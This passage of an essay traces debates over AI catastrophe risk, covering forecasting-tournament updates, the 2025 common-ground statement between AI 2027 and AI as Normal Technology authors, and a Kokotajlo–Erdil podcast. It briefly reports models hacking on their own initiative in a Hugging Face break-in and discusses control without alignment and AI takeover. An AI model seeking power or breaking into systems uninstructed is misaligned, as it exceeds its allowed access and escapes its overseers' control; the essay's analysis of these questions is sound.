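One question was whether a developer would try to disable an AI that had cost at least $10 million after it sought power. Rosenberg and colleagues counted an AI hacking on its own initiative as seeking power. OpenAI's shutdown of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in arguably qualifies, though a strict judge might object that OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability. The concerned group had given such an event a 30% chance and the sceptics 5%. Based on their 2023 answers, the median concerned participant should now put catastrophe at 30% and the median sceptic at 0.2%.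 The event was much more surprising to the sceptics, yet it leaves the two groups further apart in percentage points.

The other was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems, which it has now done many times. The concerned group gave this a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%, so it should have surprised both. But in 2023 neither group expected it to change their view of the risk much.

### The common-ground statement of 2025

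Two influential accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others described AI automating its own research and then advancing rapidly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy. That July, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. They then wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk.

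Both sides agreed that nobody had solved alignment, that AIs should not control critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. They also agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it could do virtually everything people can, and that if such AI arrived within ten years, the result would not be normal at all.

The main remaining disagreement was over whether a company could build such AI in its own data centres. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought it could, and expected progress to accelerate dramatically once AI had automated AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that AI would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit how fast it could improve. They conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. The two sides also disagreed about whether methods of controlling AI without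 aligning it would still work once it was superhuman.

Neither side gave up its position. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the other side's theses, including that progress has strict speed limits and that control without alignment is enough. A guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology explains why a middle ground is so hard to find. Some of the two sides' shared forecasts already look wrong. Both expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AI was solving long-open mathematical problems in 2026.

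### Kokotajlo and Erdil, November 2026

Patel expected a debate when he brought Kokotajlo and Erdil together on his podcast, but found they agreed on a lot. They disagreed mainly about the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029, which Kokotajlo put above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. They agreed that this wasn't a huge difference, and that either figure was high enough for the world to need a proper plan.

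If they agreed about everything else, their probabilities of a fast takeover in that period would differ by a factor of only about two and a half. Any larger difference must come from disagreement about the other steps. Patel reports that a second crux is how well AIs that far outnumber and outthink us would treat us, and whether the niceness of most current AIs is much evidence about that.

The two men's forecasts on the first crux can be checked at the end of 2028. Suppose we trusted both views equally and took the chance of an explosion by then as 50% for Kokotajlo and 20% for Erdil. If one happened, our trust in Kokotajlo's view should rise to 71%. If none happened, we should put 62% on Erdil's. This would be a better test than the Olympiad bet, and it concerns the disputed premise itself. Checking their expectations for 2027 should provide some evidence sooner. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence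 that year. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects AIs in 2027 that can beat any video game on the Steam store and fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### One premise or a whole outlook?

The sudden jump is the most common crux. It was central to the debates in 2008, 2021, 2025 and 2026, and something close to it separated the two groups in 2023. But these aren't five independent findings, because the debates were partly about the speed of AI progress and several people took part in more than one.

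The premise that a single system would take the lead was half of the argument in 2008 but has almost dropped out since. Participants may have stopped treating it as a separate premise because they expect a software explosion to produce a leader, or because they fear takeover by many AIs as much as by one. Either way, they have done little to test it. Disagreement about misaligned goals has become more prominent, and it matters most between people who already agree that a jump is fairly likely.

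The 2023 project is the best evidence that a general outlook lies behind the disagreement, since two months of careful argument changed people's views very little. But even people who reason in the same way could fail to converge if the facts that would settle the question don't exist yet. The clearest tests have come from the debates over the jump, because progress in AI research can be measured from year to year. Nobody has found a comparable test for how a superintelligence would treat people, so two people who agree about the jump could still disagree widely about the probability of takeover.
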